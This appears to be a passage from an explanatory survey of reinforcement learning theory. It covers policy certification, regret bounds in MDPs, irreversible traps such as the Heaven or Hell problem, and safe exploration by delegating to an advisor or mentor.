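The probability that HOPE's recommendation is wrong tends to zero in every communicating MDP, whether the goal is the best average reward, the best bias or Blackwell optimality. But the agent may never know that its recommendation is correct. After a million observations of the unknown reward, the estimate of θ has a margin of error of about 0.002. If θ is zero, the data still can't rule out a θ of 0.0001, which would make state 2 the better choice. More data narrows the margin but never rules out every positive value.

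To *certify* a policy, an algorithm must eventually stop and name a policy that is optimal with probability at least, say, 95 per cent, whichever MDP in the class is the true one. Boone and Tuynman prove that an algorithm with vanishing error can do this in finite time exactly when the MDP has only one *Bellman optimal* policy.

In a communicating MDP, a policy is Bellman optimal if, in every state, no action scores higher than the one the policy chooses. An action's score is its expected reward, minus the policy's average reward, plus the policy's bias in the state the action leads to. For θ = 0, the scores are as follows, with the policy's choices in bold.

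| Policy | State 1: stay | State 1: move | State 2: stay | State 2: move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle in state 1 | **0** | −1 | 1 | **1** |
| Settle in state 2 | −2 | **−2** | **0** | −1 |

Both policies pass, although settling in state 1 earns more. If θ is even slightly above or below zero, only one of them passes, and the agent can certify that policy once it has enough data.

A certificate rests on a finite amount of data, and an MDP with slightly different rewards and transitions would produce almost the same data. An algorithm that certifies a policy in one MDP is therefore likely to certify it in similar MDPs too, so the certificate is reliable only if the policy is also optimal in those. If an MDP has two Bellman optimal policies, arbitrarily small changes to it can make either one the only policy with the highest average reward. If it has just one, that policy remains the only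 Bellman optimal policy in all sufficiently close MDPs. Boone and Tuynman calculate how close the MDPs must be, and let HOPE stop when its margin of error is smaller than that distance.

Requiring only the highest average reward, rather than Blackwell optimality, doesn't help. When θ is zero, both policies meet this weaker standard, but the agent still cannot certify either one. The same is true of two coins with equal bias, where either choice is optimal but no number of tosses can prove it.

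Boone and Tuynman are more hopeful about certifying a policy that is only nearly optimal. With two coins, about 88,000 tosses of each are enough to pick, with 95 per cent confidence, one whose probability of heads is within 0.01 of the best, even if the two probabilities are equal. In MDPs, however, the known bounds on the number of observations depend on the bias of the optimal policy, which an agent cannot reliably estimate in advance. A loss of 0.01 per step may also be negligible over a short period, but it adds up without limit in an endless interaction.

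### When there is only one history

Certification also depends on the agent being able to return to the same states and retry the same actions. Without this, it may be impossible even to measure how good a policy is, because a policy's value is an average over all the histories it might produce, and an agent in the world produces only one.

Suppose a fair coin toss at the start determines every reward in an environment: always 1 after heads, always 0 after tails. Every policy has an expected average reward of 1/2, but an observer sees either only 1s or only 0s, and so cannot estimate that expectation from a single run. If the environment could be restarted, a few hundred runs would give a good estimate.

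Bowling and Elelimy point out that the real world has no reset button. They name one other condition that would let us estimate an expected sum of rewards: the measure must not depend on where the agent starts, for instance because the agent can reliably reverse its actions. They argue that the real world doesn't meet this condition either. Even when the start doesn't matter, estimating an infinite average requires an assumption about the future, because a million steps with an average reward of 0.6 are compatible with any long-run average between 0 and 1.

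Bowling and Elelimy propose judging an agent by whether some systematic change to its behaviour would have served it better in the situations it actually met. If the agent randomises enough, one can estimate this from a single history. They concede that this standard does not rank agents, because two agents meet different situations, and that benchmarks may still have to use expected reward.

### Comparing designs without knowing the best one

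Kumar and colleagues argue that an ideal can be valuable for assessing and comparing designs even if it can't be computed exactly. Their objective is the highest average reward within a limit on computing, and they expect an exact solution to be intractable even in simple environments. As an example of the objective's use, they attribute the popularity of a simple method for training neural networks to its good balance between reward and the computing it requires. Some more elaborate methods need more computing without performing much better.

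This reply is convincing when the agents run in a simulation. Comparing two agents requires an estimate of each agent's score, but not the highest possible score. Suppose two agents play the version of the coin environment in which new coins replace old ones at random, and their true averages are 0.61 and 0.60. After a million steps each, the estimates would typically be off by about 0.0005, so the order would be clear. The designer can also repeat the experiment as often as needed. The undecidability results do not prevent this comparison, because they concern finding the best policy or its value, and the designer is only running two given programs.

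The comparison still assumes that the agent will keep working after the simulation ends. After one million steps, an agent that stops working at step two million would look just as good as one that never stops. In the coin environment, a designer can rule out such a failure by inspecting the program, but this is much harder for a large neural network that keeps learning.

The ranking also applies only to the simulated environment. Kumar and colleagues treat the probabilities that define the environment as the designer's own beliefs, and say that designers typically cannot write these probabilities down in real applications. Two designers with different beliefs may build different simulators and rank the same two agents in opposite orders, and a single history from the real world may not show which designer is right.

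The designer also can't tell from a ranking how much better an agent could have done. In the coin environment, scores of 0.61 and 0.60 might both be close to the best possible or both far below it. To find out, the designer needs to compare them with something whose score is known or can at least be bounded.

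## What does regret measure, and when can it be kept small?

The *regret* of an agent after T steps is the expected total reward of the best policy for the true environment over those steps, minus the agent's own expected total. The best policy has the right information from the start, so regret measures how much reward the agent loses by lacking it. A designer can often bound this difference without knowing either total. The bound helps the designer judge how much better an agent could have done, which a ranking of two agents does not show.

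With two coins of bias 0.6 and 0.5, the best policy always tosses coin 1, and each toss of coin 2 earns 0.1 less on average. Regret is therefore 0.1 times the expected number of tosses of coin 2. For MDPs, most authors replace the best possible total with T times the highest average reward. In a communicating MDP, these two quantities differ by at most a fixed amount, however large T is.

### Three meanings of "bounded regret"

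Regret bounds usually grow more slowly than the number of steps T, for example as √T or log T. Regret is then *sublinear*, and the average shortfall per step goes to zero even if the total keeps growing. A bound of √T allows a total regret of 1,000 after a million steps and a million after 10¹² steps, but the average shortfall it allows per step falls from 0.001 to 0.000001.

A much stronger claim is that regret never exceeds some constant, however long the interaction lasts. An agent can achieve this with the two rigged coins, where one always lands heads and the other always tails. It learns which is which from a single toss, so its regret never exceeds 1. With unknown biases between 0 and 1, no agent can achieve this for every pair of coins.

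Bounded regret sometimes also means that an agent facing many separate tasks falls short of the best policy by at most a fixed amount on each. If the cap is 0.01 per task, total regret over a million tasks can reach 10,000. The total can grow in proportion to the number of tasks, and the agent need not improve from one task to the next.

### Worst-case and Bayesian regret

An agent's regret depends on the environment, so a single score for the agent has to combine its regret across many environments. *Worst-case regret* is the highest regret in any environment of a class. *Bayesian regret* is the average regret over the class, weighted by a prior.

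Bayesian regret and worst-case regret can rank agents differently. Suppose the rigged coins have the earlier weights, 0.7 for the case where coin 1 lands heads and 0.3 for the case where coin 2 does. An agent that starts with coin 1, and switches if it sees tails, has regret 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Its Bayesian regret is 0.3 and its worst-case regret is 1. An agent that picks its first coin at random has an expected regret of 0.5 in both cases, so it is better by the worst-case measure and worse by the Bayesian one.

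Minimising Bayesian regret over T steps is the same as maximising expected total reward under the prior, so the earlier points about bad priors apply here too. Bayesian regret can also be small even when regret in an unlikely environment is large. If the average over the prior is 10, regret in an environment with prior weight 1/1,000 can be as high as 10,000.

### What it costs to learn about two coins

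Suppose an agent picks a coin at random on a tenth of its steps and tosses the better coin on all others. It tosses the worse coin on one step in twenty, or 50,000 times in a million steps, for a regret of 5,000. Its regret grows by 0.005 per step for ever because it never explores less, even though this calculation assumes that it already knows which coin is better.

How much of this could a better agent avoid? In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a lower bound that Boone and Maillard (2025), in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, take as their starting point. It applies to *consistent* learners, whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T whatever the biases are. The restriction is necessary because an agent that always tosses coin 1 has no regret here, but would have linear regret if coin 2 were better. For a consistent learner and two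 coins with biases p > q, regret is at least

Regret is the expected reward a learner loses by not always choosing the best action. Suppose a learner chooses repeatedly between two actions that give a reward of 1 with probabilities p and q, where 0 < q < p < 1, and a reward of 0 otherwise. Among learners whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T on every problem of this kind, the lowest achievable regret after T choices is (p − q)/d · log T, plus terms that grow more slowly, where d = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

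The logarithms are natural. The number d measures how much evidence an average toss of the worse coin gives against the hypothesis that its bias is p. For biases of 0.6 and 0.5, d is about 0.0204. An agent that wrongly gives up on a coin may lose reward on all the remaining steps, so it has to keep the probability of this mistake to roughly 1/T. That takes evidence of about log T, which is 13.8 for a million steps, or about 677 tosses of coin 2. Each of these tosses loses 0.1 reward on average, so the leading term of the bound is about 68, compared with a regret of 5,000 under constant exploration. This term describes how regret grows when T is large, and is not an exact minimum at step one million.

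The leading term of the logarithmic formula grows as the two coins' biases get closer. After a million steps, it is about 690 for biases of 0.51 and 0.5, and about 6,900 for biases of 0.501 and 0.5. In the second case, an agent that tossed only the worse coin would have a regret of just 1,000, so a million steps are too few for the formula to describe the actual regret.

For this reason, many theorems give a bound that covers all biases at once. The hardest gap between the coins' biases shrinks as T grows, and the worst-case regret for A coins grows like √(AT). For any fixed pair of coins, a good learner's regret still grows only like log T.

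### Optimism under uncertainty

In an MDP, the agent has to learn both where its actions lead and what rewards they bring. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) introduced an algorithm for this, *UCRL2*, in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*. It assumes that the agent observes its state and knows the number of states and actions. The algorithm divides the interaction into episodes of varying length for planning, but the environment never restarts.

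1. At the start of an episode, UCRL2 calculates the average reward it has seen for each action in each state, and how often each next state followed.
2. It puts a margin of error around each estimate. The margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. Every MDP within all the margins counts as plausible.
3. Among all plausible MDPs and all policies, it looks for the pair with the highest average reward, and accepts one within 1/√t of the highest at step t.
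4. It follows this policy until it has used some action in some state as often during the episode as in all earlier episodes together. Then a new episode begins.

The true MDP is very probably among the plausible ones, so the average reward UCRL2 predicts is at least about as high as the best possible. If the agent gets the reward it predicted, it has hardly any regret. If it gets less, its model was wrong about some action it has just used, and the new data narrow the margin for that action, so the agent keeps losing reward only while it is still learning.

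The coin example has one state, so UCRL2 tosses the coin with the higher upper margin. An agent with a 95 per cent confidence level makes at most 44 plans in a million steps. Because each episode can double the count for a coin, the agent most likely ends up with 8,192 tosses of coin 2 and a regret of about 820. This is far above 68 because the margins are set very cautiously, but by then the agent has almost certainly stopped tossing coin 2, while the agent that explores at random has not.

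### Diameter, and what each symbol costs

The bounds for UCRL2 depend on the *diameter* D of the MDP, which is the expected number of steps between the two states that are furthest apart when the agent takes the fastest route. D is finite exactly when the MDP is communicating. In a corridor of ten rooms, each a single state, D is 9 if every move succeeds. With the same ten rooms, D is about 1.1 billion if each move forward succeeds with probability 1/10 and every failure sends the agent back to the first room.

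For S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, Jaksch and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the regret of UCRL2 is at most

34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ)) for every T above 1.

They also prove that no algorithm can keep its regret below a constant times √(DSAT) in every such MDP, once T is at least DSA and some mild conditions hold. Their theorem gives the constant as 0.015, but the proof as printed supports only about a quarter of that. This doesn't change how the bound depends on D, S, A and T.

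| | Why a larger value costs more | Doubling it multiplies the UCRL2 bound by | Doubling it multiplies the lower bound by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter D | After a mistake, the way back to a good state can take D steps | 2 | 1.4 |
| States S | There are more places to try each action, and more destinations to estimate | 2 | 1.4 |
| Actions A | There is more to try in each state | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Steps T | There are more steps on which to lose reward | slightly over 1.4 | 1.4 |

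The proof of the lower bound uses an MDP in which one slightly better action is hidden among many. In an example with ten states, ten actions, a diameter of 20 and a million steps, the agent gets a reward of 1 per step in good states and 0 in bad ones. It has 20 candidate actions for getting from a bad state to a good one. Nineteen work with probability 0.2, and one works with probability 0.2004. An agent that never finds the better action loses about 0.0005 in reward per step. The proof shows that any algorithm loses at least 150 in total, averaged over the possible positions of the better action.

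UCRL2 also has a logarithmic bound, proportional to D²S²A · log T divided by the gap in average reward between the best policies and the next best. As with the coins, this bound helps only if the gap is large compared with the smallest difference that can be detected in T steps.

The environment may also change. If it changes at most ℓ − 1 times, restarting UCRL2 on a fixed schedule keeps regret to the order of ℓ^(1/3) · T^(2/3), measured against the best policy for each period. This bound is sublinear in T when the number of changes is fixed. But in the variant of the coin environment where new coins keep replacing old ones, the number of changes grows in proportion to T, so the bound is linear in T.

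### Closing the gap between the bounds

Apart from constants and logarithms, the upper bound of Jaksch and colleagues exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √(DS). Later work removed this factor and replaced the diameter D with the *span*, which is never larger than D. The span is the largest difference between the biases of two starting states under an optimal policy, or roughly how much total reward an agent loses by starting in the worst state instead of the best. In the corridor with a diameter of 1.1 billion, the span is zero if every room gives the same reward.

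With the span in place of D, both bounds become √(span · S · A · T), up to logarithms. An algorithm from 2019 reached this rate, but it had to know the span in advance and solve optimisation problems that had no known efficient method. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) presents the first tractable algorithm that reaches this rate, and it needs no prior knowledge of the span. Like UCRL2, the algorithm plans for the most favourable plausible MDP. It also estimates from the data how much better it is to be in one state than another, and limits any optimism that these estimates don't support.

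The rate describes the regret only once T is large enough. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, calculate that the guarantee of Boone and Zhang reaches the optimal rate when T exceeds span¹⁰ · S⁴⁰ · A²⁰. With ten states, ten actions and a span of 10, that is 10⁷⁰ steps. Their algorithm, *FOCUS*, reaches the optimal rate when T exceeds span² · S³ · A, again leaving out constants and logarithms. In the same case, that is a million steps, or 100,000 if the designer knows the span.

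FOCUS adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has rarely tried, limits how far the estimated values of two states can differ, and solves the resulting planning problem almost exactly at each update. It treats average reward as a discounted sum with γ = 1 − 1/T, so the designer has to choose T beforehand. For an endless interaction, the designer can restart FOCUS with T doubled each time, which raises a √T bound by only a constant factor.

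FOCUS also adapts to easy environments. If transitions involve no chance and the designer knows the span, its regret grows only logarithmically with T. Zamir and colleagues also prove that an algorithm that doesn't know the span must incur an initial loss that grows essentially with the square of the span. They obtain their results using a different kind of regret, measured along the agent's own path.

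### A lower bound for each environment

The bound √(span · S · A · T) applies to the hardest MDP of a given size. A designer may instead want to know the least regret possible in one particular MDP, just as the Lai-Robbins bound gives the least regret for one pair of coins. Until recently, such results were mostly limited to *ergodic* MDPs, where the agent keeps returning to every state whatever it does and so collects data everywhere. Boone and Maillard extended them to all communicating MDPs.

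Their bound is again a constant times log T, but finding the constant requires solving an optimisation problem. A consistent learner has to visit the worse parts of the environment in proportion to log T to confirm that they are worse. Its visits to every part that an optimal policy may use have to grow faster than log T. If two rooms are equally good, for instance, the agent cannot settle in one and look into the other only about log T times. It also has to travel between all these places, and can lose reward on the way.

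In general, calculating this constant is at least as hard as every problem in the class NP, and nobody knows an efficient method for the hardest problems in that class. Boone and Maillard give a procedure for approximating the constant and leave the search for an algorithm that matches the bound to later work. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) takes up that search.

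### From optimality in the limit to sublinear regret

All of these theorems assume finitely many states that the agent can observe. For general environments, Leike and colleagues connect regret with asymptotic optimality. Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best policy *from its current position*, whereas regret compares it with a policy that has acted well since the first step. Connecting the two requires assuming that past mistakes do not matter much in the long run.

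Leike and colleagues call an environment *recoverable* if this is so. Suppose one agent follows the optimal policy from the start, and another does whatever it likes for t − 1 steps and then switches to the optimal policy. The difference between their expected values at step t must go to zero as t grows, even for the worst choice of earlier behaviour. Their theorem is that an agent has sublinear regret in an environment if

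- the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean there,
- the environment is recoverable,
- every step has a positive weight, and the weights never increase, and
- the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

The proof splits the regret after m steps into three parts. Suppose the discounted shortfall is always below ε from step t₀ on. The agent may lose all the reward in the first t₀ steps, then about ε per step, and then a little more than one effective horizon's worth of reward at the end. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and t₀ = 10,000, the total after a million steps is at most about 20,400, or 0.02 per step. A later t₀ allows a smaller ε, so regret per step goes to zero as m grows. The theorem gives no rate, because nobody knows t₀ in advance.

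A constant γ meets the conditions on weights but makes recoverability very hard to achieve. Suppose a wrong turn always leads to ten steps without reward, while the right room gives a reward of 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, the next ten steps always carry 9.6 per cent of the remaining weight, so the loss never shrinks and the environment is not recoverable. If the weight of step k is instead e^(−√k)/√k, the loss falls from 39 per cent at step 100 to 5 per cent at step 10,000 and 0.5 per cent at step one million, and the same environment is recoverable. All communicating MDPs with finitely many states are recoverable under weights like these, whose horizon keeps growing.

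Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, so it has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment of its class. Leike points out that without recoverability, regret can be linear even for the optimal discounted policy of a known environment. The earlier choice between streams E and L is an example if the agent can never reverse it. With γ = 0.95, the agent takes E, which gives more reward immediately, and then receives 2 per step instead of 2.1.

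The converse of the theorem is false. The agent described earlier, which tosses coin 2 only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, is not optimal in mean, but its regret after a million steps is only 2.

### Why regret is useful to a designer

Lu and colleagues treat Bayesian regret as the quantity a designer should minimise. Minimising it is equivalent to maximising expected reward, but regret per step falls as the agent learns, which makes a bound on it easier to interpret. A shortfall of 0.01 per step has a clear meaning even if the designer doesn't know the best possible average reward.

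Regret can also be divided among the agent's actions. Each action's share is the value of the best action given the history so far, minus the value of the action the agent chose, assuming optimal play afterwards in both cases. Lu and colleagues show that the expected sum of these shares equals the regret. If an action leads to trouble a hundred steps later, the whole loss is therefore counted at the time the agent takes that action.

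They then bound regret by

√(I · (Γ₁ + Γ₂ + … + Γ_T)) + the regret of the target policy.

Here the designer first chooses a *learning target*, which is what the agent is supposed to find out, and a *target policy* that acts on it. I is the number of bits of information about the environment that the target contains. Γₜ is the *information ratio*, the square of the reward the agent gives up at step t relative to the target policy, divided by the number of bits it gains about the target. The last term is the target policy's own shortfall relative to the optimal policy. The bound separates how much there is to learn, how much reward the agent gives up to learn it, and how well the agent will behave once it has learnt the target.

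Suppose an agent has a million steps and a million coins, with biases drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If its target is the best coin, the regret bound for Thompson sampling is √(½ · A · T · log A), where A is the number of coins and T is the number of steps. This is about 2.6 million, which is useless because the agent cannot lose more than a million. If the target is instead the first coin within 0.05 of the best, the bound for a suitable version of Thompson sampling is about 99,000, of which 49,000 is for finding such a coin and 50,000 is for settling for it. A stricter target would increase the loss from finding a coin and reduce the loss from settling for it.

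### Large environments and missing ones

The bounds for MDPs can be useless for the same reason. For the MDP with ten states, ten actions and a diameter of 20, the UCRL2 bound is 88 million after a million steps. It stays above T, the most an agent could lose, until about 12 billion steps. Such a bound is a poor guide to how the algorithm will perform. For the two coins, with D set to 1, the formula gives 197,000, but UCRL2 actually loses about 820.

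Newer algorithms have much better guarantees, but these still depend on the number of states. If an agent has two actions and treats its last 20 binary observations as its state, there are about a million states. With a span of 1, FOCUS would need about 2 × 10¹⁸ steps to reach the optimal rate, or more than 70,000 years at a million steps per second. Lu and colleagues conclude that methods in this line of work don't scale to real, complex environments.

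If some state is unreachable, the diameter is infinite and the UCRL2 bound no longer guarantees anything. UCRL2 itself can also fail, because it assumes that the state it has never visited gives the maximum reward and that any action might lead there with some tiny probability, so it may search for that state forever. Algorithms that limit the span avoid this problem.

All these guarantees also assume that the true environment is in the class they were proved for. Suppose UCRL2 assumes the two coins have fixed biases, but coin 2 would land heads every time once it had been tossed 10,000 times in a row. UCRL2 tosses coin 2 only about 8,000 times in its first million steps, so nothing it observes contradicts its assumption. A designer who makes the same assumption calculates a regret of about 820. The best policy for the true environment would toss coin 2 from the start and earn about 995,000,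 while UCRL2 earns about 599,000, so its true regret is about 396,000.

Thompson sampling over the larger class of all computable environments would allow for this possibility, and its regret there would be sublinear under suitable weights. But no computer can run that agent exactly, and the theorem doesn't show how many steps would pass before the agent made the 10,000 tosses.

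## What happens to these standards when a mistake cannot be undone?

The regret bounds for communicating MDPs assume that an agent can always find its way back to a good state, but some actions make returning impossible. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) gives the example of a robot that goes down a steep slope and may be unable to climb back up. A *trap* is a low-reward part of the environment that the agent cannot leave.

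### Heaven or Hell

Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors it has never tried. The choice itself gives no reward. Every later step gives a reward of 1 behind one door and 0 behind the other, and the agent cannot go back through either. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the Heaven or Hell problem. Let Heaven be behind door 1 in world A and behind door 2 in world B.

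If the agent takes door 1 with probability q, its regret after T steps is (1 − q)(T − 1) in world A and q(T − 1) in world B. These add up to T − 1, so in at least one world the regret is at least (T − 1)/2, which is about 500,000 after a million steps. The choice between the two rigged coins was similar, but there the agent could switch after one bad toss, so its regret never exceeded 1.

The problem remains if the agent can also wait, an action that gives a reward of 1/2 per step and leaves both doors available. Waiting looks the same in both worlds, so the agent learns nothing from it about which door is right. If it waits k steps and then takes a door, its regret is k/2 in the world where that door is right and T − 1 − k/2 in the other. These again add up to T − 1, so no learner can have sublinear regret in both worlds, however much computing power it has.

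### How a ruined agent can still meet a standard

Suppose the agent is in world A and takes door 2. After a million steps its regret is 999,999. With γ = 0.99, its gap is 0.99 at the first step. From then on every policy earns nothing, so the gap stays at 0. If the class contains only worlds A and B, every policy is asymptotically optimal, including one that picks a door at random. Lattimore and Hutter noticed this when they defined the standard in 2011, and thought it was probably unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments with traps.

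Some definitions of regret have the same weakness. Ji and Li (2023), in *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time*, measure regret along the agent's path. For each state the agent visits, they subtract what its current policy would earn from the best discounted sum attainable from there, then add up the differences. For the agent in Hell, the first difference is 99 and all the others are 0, so the total is still 99 after a million steps.

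Ji and Li prove that their algorithm keeps this total to the order of √(SAT/(1 − γ)³), up to logarithms, once T is large enough. The bound does not depend on the diameter and holds even in MDPs with traps, because falling into a trap adds at most 1/(1 − γ) to the total, however much reward the agent later misses. They also describe a variant, from earlier papers, that uses what the agent will actually earn as it continues to learn. Up to a constant factor, this variant equals the sum of the agent's gaps, so keeping it sublinear is nearly the same as weak asymptotic optimality.

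Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, finds the same problem when researchers divide an interaction into episodes and measure regret in each episode, taking the results of earlier ones as given. Algorithms with sublinear regret in this sense eventually enter every trap they come across if the class of environments is general enough.

### Exploration that ends in disaster

An agent might still meet these standards and be careful. In their 2020 paper, Cohen and colleagues prove that asymptotic optimality in all computable environments leaves no room for this. Their theorem for the strong version has two assumptions:

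- The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, and the true environment is one of these.
- In the true environment, the agent's value does not keep coming back arbitrarily close to 1, the highest possible value. They call this the "No Heaven" assumption. It still allows a reward of 1 infinitely often, provided that such rewards do not fill most of an effective horizon.

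The theorem shows that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes *inaccessible*. An event stays accessible if some situation that a program can recognise recurs forever, and a computable plan of fixed length, started from that situation, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. For weakly optimal agents, the theorem covers only situations that recur on a positive share of all steps.

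If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either is destroyed or loses any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome *incapacitation*, because a capable agent in the real world normally has such opportunities. They do not apply the word to a chess program, which could never destroy itself.

The proof extends the argument about a hidden reward. Suppose a robot earns 1/2 per step on a plateau, and each step off the edge has a 1 in 100 chance of breaking it permanently. If the robot stopped stepping off after 20 attempts, it could not distinguish its environment from one in which the 21st attempt brings a reward of 1 per step for ever. In that environment its gap would stay at about 1/2, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. The robot therefore has to keep stepping off the edge for as long as it works. It has about 1 chance in 23,000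 of surviving 1,000 attempts, and no chance of surviving infinitely many.

One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from high enough would let them fly, but never tried it. An agent would have to try the jump to be optimal in the limit in every computable environment.

The theorem needs the No Heaven assumption because an agent that already earns nearly 1 per step has nothing to gain from another attempt. But Cohen and colleagues add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq explore in this way even where the assumption fails. The theorem doesn't specify when the disaster will happen, and it may come long after any practical lifetime. The result also depends on the size of the environment class. If the designer can exclude the environment where the 21st attempt leads to paradise, the robot no longer has a reason to make that attempt.

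### Assuming recovery, knowledge or a prior

Most theorists assume that every mistake is recoverable, either because the MDP is communicating or because someone resets the agent from time to time. Cohen and colleagues consider this riskier than other simplifications. An algorithm designed for one kind of noise often does only slightly worse with another, but an algorithm designed for recoverable mistakes may fail completely when they are not, because it does not account for disaster. A designer can sometimes make the assumption true. Cohen and colleagues compare this to parents arranging a child's surroundings so that the child could break an arm but not a neck. Kosoy replies that for tasks such as surgery or flying a spaceship, a safe simulation may lack details that matter.

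The designer can also supply knowledge of the environment. The methods in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* require a graph that lists, for each state and action, the states that may follow. The graph shows which regions an agent can stay in forever, and existing methods can explore these regions safely. In the Heaven or Hell problem, however, the graph would show only that both doors are one-way.

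Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, give the agent an action it knows is safe. At each step an input arrives, and the agent either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy, for a reward that is at most 1 but has no lower limit. As with waiting at the doors, abstaining teaches the agent nothing, so a safe action alone is not enough. Liaw and Plaut also assume that similar inputs bring similar rewards, and that the existing policy earns a positive reward on the most familiar input. Even then, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret over T steps if every input lies at distance T from the familiar one. A single attempt might bring a loss proportional to T, and never trying might forgo a total reward of T.

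If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a cautious algorithm can achieve sublinear regret. It acts only on inputs within a distance of ln T from the familiar input, where T is the number of steps (about 14 for a million steps), and it stops acting in a small region once the data show that acting there does harm. Losses can be huge in this model, but it contains no traps, because the agent's actions do not affect which inputs come next.

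A Bayes-optimal agent needs none of these guarantees. With prior weights of 0.7 on world A and 0.3 on world B, it takes door 1 and has a 30 per cent chance of ending up in Hell for ever. Its Bayesian regret is 0.3(T − 1), and no other agent has less under that prior.

Like AIXI, such an agent may stop exploring, perhaps before it comes to harm. Cohen and colleagues give an example with γ = 0.9, in which one action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives no reward at first and has a one in two chance of ever starting to give 1. At the first step, one try of this second action raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if a try at step 100 fails, the agent is 99 per cent sure that the action will never give a reward. The value of another try is then at most 0.455, which is below 0.5, so the agent does not try it again. Cohen and colleagues find this reasonable, given what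 happens to agents that never stop exploring. Stopping protects the agent only if its prior is good, since a dogmatic prior can also hold an agent to a policy that leads into a trap.

### Delegating to an advisor

Kosoy lets the agent ask an advisor for help. At each step, the agent either acts itself or delegates to the advisor and sees what the advisor does. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing a finite-state MDP and the advisor's behaviour in it. In every state, the advisor must avoid any action that lowers the best attainable long-run value, so it never enters a trap. It must also take a Blackwell optimal action with probability above some fixed threshold.

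The agent uses a form of Thompson sampling, but it checks each action against every hypothesis still on its list. If the advisor would never take that action if one of them were true, the action might lead into a trap, so the agent delegates to the advisor instead. It also drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

In the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent might draw world A and want to take door 1. The advisor would never take door 1 in world B, so the agent delegates the choice to the advisor. The advisor takes the correct door, which also reveals which world the agent is in, and the agent has no regret.

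Kosoy divides regret by the total weight of all steps, so that it lies between 0 and 1, and proves that the result is at most a constant times (1 − γ)^(1/4), which goes to 0 as γ goes to 1. The number of delegations grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If 1 − γ shrinks by a factor of 10,000, the effective horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, while the regret bound falls to a tenth and the number of delegations grows only tenfold.

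The agent's loss is measured against the optimal policy, and the advisor can be much worse than that policy. With two coins of bias 0.6 and 0.5, an advisor who picks which coin to toss at random meets both conditions, because neither coin is a trap. An agent that always delegated would lose 0.05 per step on average forever, but the loss per step of Kosoy's agent goes to zero.

The constant grows quickly with the number of hypotheses. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and two actions, the advisor acts optimally at least a tenth of the time, and an ordinary mistake loses about one step's reward. Even if we set the one unspecified factor in the bound to 1, the bound is below 1 only when 1 − γ is less than about 2 × 10⁻⁸. The designer also has to choose γ beforehand, because the algorithm's settings depend on it.

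### Asking a mentor when no state repeats

With finitely many states, an agent could eventually ask about every one. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many, so the agent may never see the same state twice. They call the helper a mentor. The agent observes its state and can ask what the mentor would do there, but it doesn't use any rewards it receives. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward over T steps minus the agent's, where both start from the same state and then act separately. An agent that enters Hell while the mentor enters Heaven has a regret of T − 1.

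Their proof builds up to this problem from an easier one:

1. The agent only has to predict the mentor's choices, and hears the right answer after every step. If the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is not too varied, and chance spreads the states widely enough, a standard algorithm makes a number of wrong predictions that grows only like log T.
2. The agent now asks on only about k of the T steps, chosen at random. This multiplies the bound on wrong predictions by T/k.
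3. Mistakes can now be catastrophic. Before following a prediction, the agent looks for an earlier state in which it asked for help and the mentor took the predicted action. If the nearest such state is more than a distance ε away, it asks the mentor. Otherwise a wrong prediction adds at most Lε to the probability of catastrophe, where L is a constant.
4. In an MDP, a wrong action may lead to worse states than the mentor's action would. Plaut and colleagues show that regret is at most the number of wrong predictions plus T times the total risk from step 3.

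Step 3 extends a result from *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), which covered one algorithm and considered only safety.

Suppose each state is a single number and T is a million. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent asks the mentor for help on about 32,000 steps and sets ε to 0.001. It makes about 32 wrong predictions, which together add about 0.03 to the probability of catastrophe. Its regret is then at most about 32,000, or 0.03 per step. Regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than T, so the agent comes to match the mentor and needs help on a shrinking share of steps.

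The constant L in step 3 comes from an assumption called *local generalisation*. Under this assumption, an agent in state s that copies what the mentor did in state s′ raises the probability of catastrophe by at most L times the distance between s and s′, compared with doing what the mentor would do in s. In an MDP, the same limit applies to the change in next-state probabilities.

Whether local generalisation is plausible depends on how the designer describes the states. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good description would have to place the two spots far apart. The agent must be able to measure the distance to the nearest relevant earlier state without error, though it doesn't need to know L or the description itself. Plaut and colleagues compare this ability to a perfect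 detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. They report that without local generalisation, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even for a simple class of mentor policies.

The guarantee gets much weaker as states become more complex. If it takes n numbers to describe a state, both regret and the number of questions grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), because the agent has to cover an n-dimensional space with its questions. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

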